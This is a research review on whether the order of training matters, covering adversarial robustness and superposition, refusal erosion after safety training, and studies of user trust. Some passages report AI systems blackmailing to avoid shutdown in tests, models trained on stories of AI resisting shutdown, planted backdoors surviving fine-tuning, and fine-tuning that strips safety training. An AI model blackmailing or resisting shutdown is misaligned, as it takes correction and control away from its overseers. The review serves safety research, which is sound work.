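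where x is the neurons' activity, x′ is the reconstruction, z is the list of features and λ sets how strongly the training favours lists with few active entries.

### Better reconstruction in robust image models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, first used toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often the features were active. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In one pair of networks, the average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

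They then studied versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version, allowing 8, 16 or 32 features to be active at a time. At each setting, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust models more accurately.

Superposition makes reconstruction harder, so Gorton and Lewis took the easier reconstruction as evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition in real networks too. This evidence is indirect, because a robust network's activity might follow simpler patterns for some other reason, although Gorton and Lewis could not think of one. They also could not change the superposition in ResNet-18 directly to see whether its robustness changed.

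In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) found that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In an artificial task, they gave a network enough room to represent every class separately, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. But they stress that networks can be vulnerable for other reasons. Training could therefore make a network more robust without reducing its superposition or making it easier to interpret.

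### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training sometimes increases the number of features. They ran a sparse autoencoder on many inputs and calculated each feature's share of the total activity, pᵢ. From these shares they calculated the entropy, which is higher when the activity is spread more evenly, and turned it into a number of "effective features", F:

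$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i \qquad\qquad F=\exp(H(p))$$

The amount of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, N. A ratio above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons.

For example, if four features each account for a quarter of the activity in a layer with two neurons, F is 4 and F/N is 2. If one feature accounts for 70% of the activity and the other three for 10% each, F is about 2.6 and F/N about 1.3, because rarely used features count for less.

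Bereska and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing, and varied the number of classes the networks had to tell apart. Adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to a factor of two when there were two classes, but cut it by up to 60% when there were ten. The effect also depended on network size. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons lost features however easy the task was, while those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes.

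Robustness training removes features from a network with little spare capacity and adds features that help defend a network with plenty. The researchers call these patterns scarcity and abundance. Both can occur in one network. In a ResNet-18 trained on small colour photographs, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold. When the researchers made the network a quarter as wide, the growth in the deep layers disappeared.

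These findings may be compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis. Their ResNet-18 models had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes instead of ten, which could have pushed the networks towards scarcity. Also, one team compared reconstruction errors while the other counted features. Feature counts depend on the size and settings of the autoencoder, so they are useful mainly for comparing networks analysed in the same way.

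Having fewer features could fully explain why robust models look clearer only if adversarial training always reduced their number. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the training may instead replace shortcuts that people can't recognise with richer features that they can. It is also possible that only networks under scarcity become clearer. The researchers did not measure how well people understood the features, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

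### Which features disappear

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, traces the reduction to non-robust features, which are patterns that help a model predict correctly on ordinary inputs but that a small disturbance can destroy. The fine texture of an animal's fur might be one example.

Elimadi used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis but decided in advance which features would be robust. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 were weak (multiplied by 0.2). The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. The ordinary networks kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

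The toy data made this result likely. The attacks had a length of roughly 1 or more, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2, so an attacker could easily overwhelm it. In real networks, features probably do not fall into two such distinct groups. The experiment also measured only how well the network reconstructed its input, and Elimadi leaves open whether less superposition makes a real model easier to interpret.

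### A matched pair of language models

A second paper by Elimadi, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), compared two versions of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Both started from the same pretrained weights and received further training on the same 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. One received ordinary training and the other adversarial training.

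The attacks altered the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model, not the text. After training, an attack raised the ordinary model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36. Robustness to such attacks does not necessarily protect a model from misleading or cleverly worded requests.

The main test was a simple language task in which the model should continue "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom passed the bill to" with "Anna". Both versions preferred the right name more than 99% of the time, so a difference in their inner workings would not simply reflect a difference in skill.

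Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of each model. The reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model than for the ordinary one. On the name task, the robust model had 1,196 features active at the relevant points, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary model. In the robust model, 276 features accounted for 90% of the features' estimated influence on the answer, compared with 343 in the ordinary model.

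Fewer features do not guarantee a simpler mechanism, because the connections between them could be more complicated. Elimadi therefore also looked for circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that can reproduce a particular behaviour on its own. The model has 156 components joined by 32,491 connections, or edges. For each model, Elimadi

1. ran the original prompts and copies with the two names swapped;
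2. estimated how much each edge affected the choice of name;
3. kept the k most influential edges as they were and gave every other edge its value from the swapped prompt;
4. measured how much of the model's original preference for the right name remained.

The result of the last step is the circuit's faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness}(k)=\frac{Y_k-Y_{\text{swapped}}}{Y_{\text{original}}-Y_{\text{swapped}}}$$

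Y measures how strongly the model prefers the right name. If Y is 4 on the original prompts, −4 with every edge swapped, and 3.2 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 7.2 ÷ 8, or 90%.

The table gives the smallest circuit that reached each level of faithfulness, among the sizes Elimadi tried:

| Faithfulness | Edges in the ordinary model | Edges in the robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
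| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model had the smaller circuit at 70% faithfulness, but the robust model had a much smaller one at 90% and 95%. Elimadi regards anything below 85% as too incomplete to count as a circuit. High faithfulness also matters more to someone looking for rare failures, since the cause could lie in the part a rough circuit leaves out.

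The large ratios partly reflect small differences in faithfulness. With 1,000 edges, faithfulness was 91% in the robust model and 87% in the ordinary one. Adding more edges to the ordinary model's circuit helped very little, so it took another 3,000 to reach 90%.

The result at 95% faithfulness also depends on whether a circuit only has to reach that level or has to stay above it as edges are added. The robust model's circuit reached 97% with 2,000 edges, fell to 92% with 4,000 and rose to 98% with 8,000. Under the stricter criterion, the robust model needs 8,000 edges and the ordinary one 16,000, which reduces the gap from eightfold to twofold.

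Other versions of the model gave similar results. Elimadi trained six robust versions using attacks of different strengths, and each needed at most 2,000 edges at both 90% and 95%. In another pair, trained on a different collection of text, the robust model needed 1,000 edges at 90% and 2,000 at 95%, while the ordinary model needed 4,000 and 8,000. But Elimadi searched for each circuit only once, using 200 prompts, and did not repeat the ordinary training with other random seeds, so nobody yet knows how much the edge counts vary by chance.

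A smaller circuit is also not an explanation in itself, because a person would still have to work out what 1,000 edges do. The experiment did not test whether anyone could.

### Clarity or lost information

The robust model did worse on a second task. Given a sentence that says a war began in 1732 and breaks off partway through the year it ended, at "17", the model should continue with a number above 32. Elimadi scored the model by adding up the probabilities it gave to later years and subtracting those it gave to earlier years or the same year, so a perfect score would be 1. The ordinary model scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442. Across the six robust versions, the score generally fell as robustness rose.

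The robust model also used fewer features on the year task, 360 against 563, but here the reduction may be a sign that the model had partly lost the skill. Elimadi therefore does not treat this task as a fair comparison of circuit size, even though the robust model's circuit was also smaller at 95% faithfulness.

On the name task, the robust model used 26% fewer features but its accuracy barely changed, so many of the missing features were probably unnecessary for that task. But the task was easy for both models, and small losses are hard to detect when scores are close to 100%. Some of the missing features may also have been useful for other tasks.

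Whether dropping features improves a model depends on what the features did. If a medical model stops using a quirk of one hospital's scanner, it becomes easier to understand and probably more reliable. But a slight rise in a laboratory value can be an early sign of illness, even if a small change to the input could hide it. A model that ignored the rise would be simpler but would miss some patients.

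Researchers could separate the two cases by comparing robust and ordinary models that perform equally well on many tasks, then asking people to predict each model's mistakes from its explanations. If people predicted the robust model's mistakes more accurately, its missing features would look more like a gain in clarity. The experiments with autoencoders and circuits did not include such a test.

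### Training for interpretability to gain robustness

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the reverse, whether image classifiers trained to have clear saliency maps could withstand attacks. During training, they rewarded each network for producing maps that resembled a set of target maps, and penalised large gradients.

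The best target maps came from a network that had already been through adversarial training. For comparison, the researchers also used maps from an ordinary network and maps from the robust network with the pixels scrambled. These are some of their results on small colour photographs:

| Training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 90.3% | 59.4% |
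| Penalty on large gradients only | 85.4% | 32.3% |
| Matching a robust network's maps | 85.7% | 46.6% |
| Matching the same maps, scrambled | 85.7% | 29.2% |
| Matching an ordinary network's maps | 84.4% | 28.0% |

Much of the improvement came from the smaller gradients, since even scrambled maps raised accuracy under attack from 0.7% to 29.2%. The intact maps from the robust network added another 17 percentage points, so their content mattered too. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, scrambling more of each map steadily reduced robustness.

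The target maps came from another network that had to be made robust first, so this is not a clean case of putting interpretability first. Without that network's maps, matching worked no better than penalising large gradients. Noack and colleagues say they did not intend the method as a practical defence. A better test would use target maps made by people, for instance by marking the animal in each photograph.

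Other researchers have trained models to give stable explanations, which change little when the input changes slightly. *SAFARI* (2022) reports that adversarial training made explanations much more stable but reduced accuracy. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020), most methods that trained directly for stable explanations kept them more stable under large disturbances to the input than adversarial training did. Stability is useful, but a stable explanation can still be wrong or impossible to understand.

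Developers can also pursue robustness and explainability in the same training run. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (2022) describes a method called FLAT, which trains text classifiers to give the same answer, and to rely on the same words or their synonyms, before and after an attack. These classifiers were more accurate under attack than classifiers given only adversarial training, including under six kinds of attack not used in training. Adding an explanation-related goal did not have to weaken robustness, at least for text classifiers.

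### The missing swap test

No published experiment appears to apply robustness training and interpretability training in both orders. Most of the experiments compare models with and without robustness training.

Such comparisons can still test for foreclosure, where robustness training makes later interpretability work impractical. If that had happened, autoencoders should have reconstructed the robust models' activations badly, and the models' faithful circuits should have been much larger. Gorton and Lewis found the opposite, as did Elimadi. Their results count against foreclosure in the models they tested but don't rule out a smaller order effect.

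Evidence on robustness training early in a language model's development is also weak. Elimadi first tried to train the models from scratch, but the normally trained model chose the right name only 55.4% of the time, so there was no reliable behaviour to compare. An adversarially trained version looked robust against the simple attack used in its training but failed badly against a stronger one. Elimadi then switched to a pretrained model, so adversarial training came after most of the model's learning had taken place.

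The results may not carry over to larger models either. GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and Bereska and colleagues found that extra capacity can turn a loss of features into a gain. But larger models also have to do far more, which could make their capacity scarce again.

GPT-2 Small is small enough that researchers could feasibly test whether the order of training matters. One copy would get 500 million tokens of adversarial training, followed by 500 million tokens of training that rewards simpler internal activity. A second copy would get the same two steps in reverse order. The researchers would then compare the copies' robustness, circuits and performance on a wide range of tasks. If later training overrides earlier training, each copy should do better on whatever it was trained for last. If the two kinds of training support each other, as the image studies suggest they might,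 the copies could end up much alike.

A team that analyses a finished model before making it robust also loses time, because it has to repeat the analysis afterwards. In Elimadi's experiment, analysing each model required training an autoencoder on 300 million tokens and running a separate search for circuits.

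## Experiments on when safety training is given to language models

Experiments on language models come closer to the swap test than those on image classifiers. Most of them concern safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or avoid harmful actions. Refusal is part of robustness, because some users word their requests to make a model misbehave. Preference training, which often comes next, rewards answers people like, so it relates more to user trust. None of these experiments includes training for explainability, although one measures how easily researchers can detect harmful text from a model's internal activity.

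### How harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can easily undo safety training. According to *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), Qi and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2024) that fine-tuning a model on ten examples written to break its safety training could do so. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless requests and answers also weakened it, but less.

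*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) lists explanations that researchers have proposed since. Safety training seems to change mainly the first few words of a model's answers, and it may depend on a small share of the neurons. One theory is that fine-tuned models drift back towards what they learned in pretraining. However, backdoors that researchers planted in language models after pretraining survived further fine-tuning and even adversarial training, unlike the image watermarks described earlier.

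A model that stops refusing harmful requests may still distinguish them from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a request's harmfulness could still be read from models' internal activity as their refusals declined. Fine-tuning may therefore have weakened the link between detecting harm and refusing.

Published models show a similar loss of safety. The developers of OLMo 3, an open family of language models, release a copy after each training stage, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter versions. On one set of harmful requests, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning cut this rate to 3.0% in the chat version. Preference training then raised it, and reinforcement learning lowered it to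 3.9%. The comparison shows that safety eroded during training, but it can't establish whether the order of the stages mattered, because they used different data and came in only one order.

### Six copies with the same test results

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) tests whether the last text in pretraining affects how much refusal a model loses later. The researchers took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been partly trained, on about 49 billion tokens, and trained six copies of it on another 500 million tokens each. Each copy received a different kind of text: general web pages, web pages chosen by a different filter, writing about values and how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics, or computer-generated educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and criticism or revisions of those drafts.

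All six copies then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included some examples of refusals, followed by the same preference training for general helpfulness. After supervised fine-tuning, the web-text and safety-text copies scored within about one or two points of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability.

Lu and colleagues define refusal erosion as the drop in refusals caused by the training that follows:

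$$E = R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}$$

R is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, averaged over three sets of requests.

| Last text in pretraining | Refusals before preference training | Refusals after | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 89.5% | 57.3% | 32.2 points |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 64.2% | 24.0 points |

The safety-text copy's refusal rate fell by 24.0 points and the other copy's by 32.2, so the protection was 8.2 points. The final refusal rates differ by only 6.9 points because the safety-text copy started 1.3 points lower. Measuring erosion, the drop from each copy's own starting rate, accounts for that difference.

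The protection was 3.3 points on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and 16.2 points on the unsafe requests in XSTest, where both copies lost far more.

Mathematics and the second kind of web text gave no protection. The writing about values had almost no overall effect, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, so the safety-text copy probably learned more than stock phrases. The effect of the educational text is harder to explain, because it protected refusals on some tests, and after preference training the copy trained on it had an overall refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the safety-text copy.

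Lu and colleagues also checked whether preference training had simply changed the safety-text copy less. It had changed the weights of both main copies by about the same amount.

### The same texts in opposite orders

The comparison of six copies varies the content of the last text. To test the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on both the safety text and the second kind of web text, with 500 million tokens of each. One copy got the safety text last and the other first. Both then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the researchers repeated the later stages with three random seeds.

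| Set of harmful requests | Erosion with safety text last | Erosion with safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Average | 20.9 | 35.9 |

This experiment tested the effect of order directly by changing when the safety text was given, and it found a difference of 15 points. Giving the safety text first protected the model about as little as leaving it out.

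The result fits neither simple account of path dependence. The web text removed most of the benefit of the earlier safety text, as low path dependence would predict. But whichever text came last had an effect that persisted through two further stages of identical training, although it was hard to detect in tests until the second stage had begun.

The swap involved safety text and ordinary web text, so it is relevant to how long a safety property lasts, not to how robustness and explainability affect each other.

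### Other kinds of training and longer pretraining

The protection did not depend on preference training. Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the web-text and safety-text copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both copies reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy. After training on a second arithmetic task, refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

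The result was similar in a second family of models, Pythia, where erosion was 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 points after safety text. This evidence is a little weaker because the safety-text copy started almost 5 points lower.

The effect faded when the same 500 million tokens came after longer pretraining:

| Earlier training | Final text as a share of earlier training | Protection from safety text |
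|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The first figure is slightly higher than the earlier 8.2 because these tests kept some requests that also appeared in the safety text. The middle figure varied so much between runs that the true effect could be zero. The researchers also returned to the 49-billion-token model and shortened the final text. The protection was still clear with 50 million tokens but almost vanished with 5 million.

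If the effect depends on the share of safety text in the training data, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to match the 1% share. Lu and colleagues did not test an amount that large, so it is unclear whether it would restore the effect.

However, the safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on tests of general ability. A separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were, so keeping more refusals did not clearly make the model safer.

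### Starting safety training early or late

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety training began. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, using only text that a filter had classed as safe until they added safety material 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through. This material consisted of harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and harmful passages containing a special warning marker. A fourth version trained only on the safe text.

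They then generated answers in two ways. One was ordinary sampling. The other, called SafeBeam, develops several possible answers at once and discards those in which the model predicts that the warning marker is likely to come next. The best starting point depended on the method:

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
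| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on harmless mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Under attack by text optimised to defeat refusals | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

After pretraining, the version of the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. Removing harmful material from the training data did not teach the model how to respond to such material.

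Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers meant to distinguish safe from harmful text using only a model's internal activity. The probes worked better on models whose safety training had started earlier, especially when it included the warning markers. Early safety training therefore made one feature of these models easier to interpret. But a model can refuse less often while probes still detect harmfulness, so a good probe does not guarantee safe behaviour.

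The experiment's main weakness is that starting safety training earlier also means using more safety data. The 0% version received safety data for all 600 billion tokens, the 20% version for the last 480 billion and the 60% version for the last 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that the versions with the most safety data were not consistently the safest, so timing must matter as well as quantity.

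This reply rules out the idea that more safety data is always better, but a moderate amount might still work best whenever a model receives it. The reply also does not apply to the probe results, which improved as the amount of safety data grew. A cleaner experiment would give every model the same 240 billion tokens containing safety material and vary only when they appear in training.

All three versions with safety material also kept receiving it until pretraining ended, so none had safety training that began early and then stopped, the order that worked badly for Lu and colleagues. The two studies are therefore compatible, since an early start may help as long as the safety training continues.

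### Documents about well-behaved AI

Safety material can also describe how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave some of them computer-generated documents as about 1% of their training text. The documents included news articles, lectures and stories about AI systems that are tempted, for example to avoid shutdown, and either resist or give in.

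The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. On scenarios related to the documents, a model without extra documents chose the harmful action 45% of the time. The rate fell to 9% with documents about well-behaved AI and rose to 51% with documents about badly behaved AI.

All the models then received identical supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had been shown good examples. The difference persisted through this later training, but it is not evidence of an order effect because the two models had been shown different material.

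Tice and colleagues compared adding the good examples throughout training with adding them only in an extra stage at the end, which made up about 1% of the total. After identical later training, the model given examples throughout chose the harmful action 13.2% of the time, and the model given them only at the end did so 15.2% of the time. The late examples achieved nearly as much with about a tenth of the data. Lu and colleagues also found that late text had a large influence for its size.

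In one contrary result, the model that had seen bad examples throughout behaved better after the later training than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct with later training. They trained each model only once, and tested it by having it choose between two written actions, which is much simpler than acting well in a real task.

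### Safety and helpfulness in both orders

Developers often train a model for one goal and then for another. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tried both orders on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They scored each goal by the share of test cases in which training had moved the model towards the better of two answers, so a score of 50% means no overall change.

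| Order | Final harmlessness score | Final helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 59.7% | 55.4% |

Training for harmlessness first gave slightly better scores on both goals. If the later goal always overrode the earlier one, each would have scored best when it came second. That did happen with verbosity and coherence, which each scored about 3 or 4 points higher when trained last. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the amount of forgetting depends on how compatible the goals are and how strong each one's training signal is, as well as on their order.

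The order of training can change the balance between two goals even when their average score changes little. *OrthAlign* (2025) presents a method meant to stop two goals, here helpfulness and harmlessness, from interfering with each other. When helpfulness came last, the model scored 71.1% on helpfulness and 88.1% on harmlessness, an average of 79.6%. When harmlessness came last, it scored 61.9% on helpfulness and 92.7% on harmlessness, an average of 77.3%. *OrthAlign* treats the method as robust to order, but a developer who cares most about one goal would have good reason to choose the order carefully.

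Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied models that use simulated tools, for example to delete files or dispatch firefighters. Most of the requests were legitimate, but a careless action could do harm. Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for safety and helpfulness in both orders, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

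$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{Safety}(S\rightarrow H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

In the experiment, an average of 84% of the gain from safety training persisted after helpfulness training. The gain is measured relative to helpfulness training alone. For example, if helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1 and safety training alone gave 2, safety training followed by helpfulness training would give 1.84. Plaut had expected helpfulness training to undo much more of the gain, as it had in chat models.

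The order of training changed the balance between safety and helpfulness in these agents, but in every order, safer models were less helpful. Training for both goals at once also led to a compromise, although the training data contained examples that were both safe and helpful.

### How easily later training reverses the effect

A small amount of later training can reverse the effect of a large amount of earlier training, even in a model with about 110 billion parameters. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They did this during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest.

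When the charter and the price later favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour price over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its priorities would have missed the change.

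This ease of reversal is evidence against foreclosure, since a developer could easily correct an unwanted tendency later, but it also means that a little careless training can undo good work. Reversal may be harder for behaviours that a model learns over a whole pretraining run. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites evidence that behaviours learned in pretraining are harder to remove through later training than the reverse.

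### Whether the results carry over to frontier models

The two published tests closest to commercial practice disagree. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an attempt to repeat the approach of Tice and colleagues on a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of text about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

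The copies still ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic tests, where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. On most chat tests, the copies trained on good examples scored about the same as those trained on bad examples.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models, together with stories about admirable AI systems. In a test where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of training on the principles lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude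 Opus 4.5.

The later training may explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI followed the documents with training only for reasoning, while Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness, which pushed in the same direction as the documents. The documents also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much the later training mattered. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical fine-tuning, depending on the documents they had trained on beforehand. Early material can therefore change what a model learns from later examples, which is different from its effects lasting through later training.

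For frontier models, an early safety step seems most likely to last when later training supports it, and least likely when developers follow it with long training for something else. The 15-point order effect comes from 1-billion-parameter models with short pretraining. Swapping safety and helpfulness training in 8-billion-parameter models produced differences of about 2 to 10 points. The largest model in any of the swap tests had 14 billion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic compared models with and without early documents, not the same steps in two orders.

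## Studies of users: whether early trust can be corrected later

Users can often correct their early trust in a system, but mainly when they quickly find out whether its advice was right. Without that feedback, even a very bad record may not change how much they rely on it. Explanations are a poor substitute for feedback because they can also make wrong answers more convincing.

Users' early trust or distrust of a system can persist after its performance changes. If it makes mistakes in its first weeks, users may keep ignoring it after it becomes reliable. If it does well at first, they may keep relying on it when it fails, even after a warning. Both problems are reasons to verify a system before users form an opinion of it, but the remedies differ, because developers have to win users back in the first case and make them more careful in the second.

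### Robots and algorithms that make mistakes

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot whose automatic mode became unreliable at different points in the run. The failures affected people's trust and how often and when they switched modes. But trust depended more on the participants' own actions than on the robot's performance, so even trust based on experience may not match a system's reliability.

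*Second chance for a first impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) cites a later experiment by Desai's group in which early failures damaged trust more than late ones. Researchers can miss this damage if they ask about trust only at the end of a run.

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) reports a 2015 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake tended to avoid it and prefer a human. This reaction is often called algorithm aversion. The finding concerns whether people saw an error, not when, so it isn't evidence of an order effect.

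### The same 40 images in opposite orders

Nourani, King and Ragan came close to a swap test. They showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a species label from a simulated classifier and a highlighted area that explained the label. Nineteen of the labels were right and 21 were wrong. One group saw all the right labels first, and the other all the wrong ones. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five images. About half had studied entomology at university for at least a year.

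The order of the labels made a large difference to the trained participants. Those who saw the wrong labels first had much lower average trust, which rose only slightly as the labels improved. One of them wrote, "Strangely, the system accuracy got much better towards the end", but no longer trusted the system by then. Of the 28 trained participants who saw the right labels first, 21 said their trust started high and fell when the errors began. The untrained participants trusted the system too much in either order, probably because they could not spot its mistakes.

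Partial eta squared, a common measure of such effects, is the share of the variation in results that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors in the analysis. For the interaction between order and training, it is about 0.20, which is large by the usual rules of thumb.

However, average trust includes the early ratings, when the two groups saw labels of very different quality. On a trust questionnaire at the end, the difference between the orders narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The low trust was also partly deserved, since the system was wrong more than half the time. Low trust was clearly a mistake only during the last 19 images, when every label was right.

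### Starting with a system's strengths

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found evidence of both problems in one experiment, reported in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*. They asked 110 students to use a video-search system to check whether cooks were following a list of kitchen rules. Four of the rules involved things the system recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. Some students started with the first kind of rule and others with the second. About half of each group also saw explanations, including the video segments behind each answer.

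Students who saw the system's strengths first made more mistakes, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated what it did well. Partial eta squared was about 0.06 for both effects, much smaller than in the insect study.

Explanations did not significantly reduce mistakes in either order. They made students more confident that they could predict the system's answers, but students predicted about 60% of them correctly with or without explanations, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

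### Three sessions in a week

Tolmeijer and colleagues followed 201 people over three sessions, two days apart. In each session, participants searched twice for a house that met a list of requirements, and could ask a system for a suggestion. Within a session, the suggestions were either all right or all wrong. Each of the eight groups had a different sequence of right and wrong sessions, which covered every possible sequence. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each session.

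People who received correct suggestions only in the first session had higher average trust than people who received them only in the last (p = 0.013). But when two of the three sessions had correct suggestions, the order made no significant difference. Trust also recovered from a bad start, rising when the second session went well and again after the third.

The last session is a better test of the lasting effects of order than an average over the week. The table shows how often people who looked at a suggestion in that session accepted it. Each cell gives the rate for the first search, then the second.

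| First two sessions | Last session's suggestions right | Last session's suggestions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 84%, 89% | 11%, 11% |
| Right, wrong | 71%, 93% | 7%, 21% |
| Wrong, right | 53%, 72% | 6%, 6% |
| Wrong, wrong | 67%, 73% | 13%, 14% |

People could compare the suggested house with the requirements, so two good early sessions did not make them more likely to accept a bad suggestion later.

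A bad start may have had a more lasting effect. The groups in the second and third rows had the same kinds of session in opposite orders, and the group that started badly accepted fewer good suggestions in the last session. But each of these figures comes from only 14 to 18 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

People who stop consulting a system cannot find out that it has improved. In the group that received only wrong suggestions, the share who asked for a suggestion fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last.

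### A larger study with smaller effects

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, argued that earlier studies differed too much from how people correct AI models in practice. They ran two experiments with 713 people in total. In each blurred photograph, a supposed AI model had drawn a box around a face, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

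In the first experiment, the model was right 60% of the time overall, but depending on the group, its accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, fell from 80% to 40% or stayed constant. The order had only a small effect. On difficult images where the model had placed its box wrongly, participants' boxes overlapped the model's by 19% if the model had started badly and by 24% otherwise. The groups' final trust ratings were almost identical.

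In the second experiment, participants completed a session with a good, average or poor model, and were then told that it had been updated. The next session was the same for everyone, and in it the groups agreed with the model about equally often and again gave similar trust ratings.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a system has been updated. This is encouraging for a hospital that repairs a warning system and tells its nurses. But participants in the study could check each box by eye, while a nurse may have to wait hours to learn whether an alert was right.

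### Language-model assistants with good and bad records

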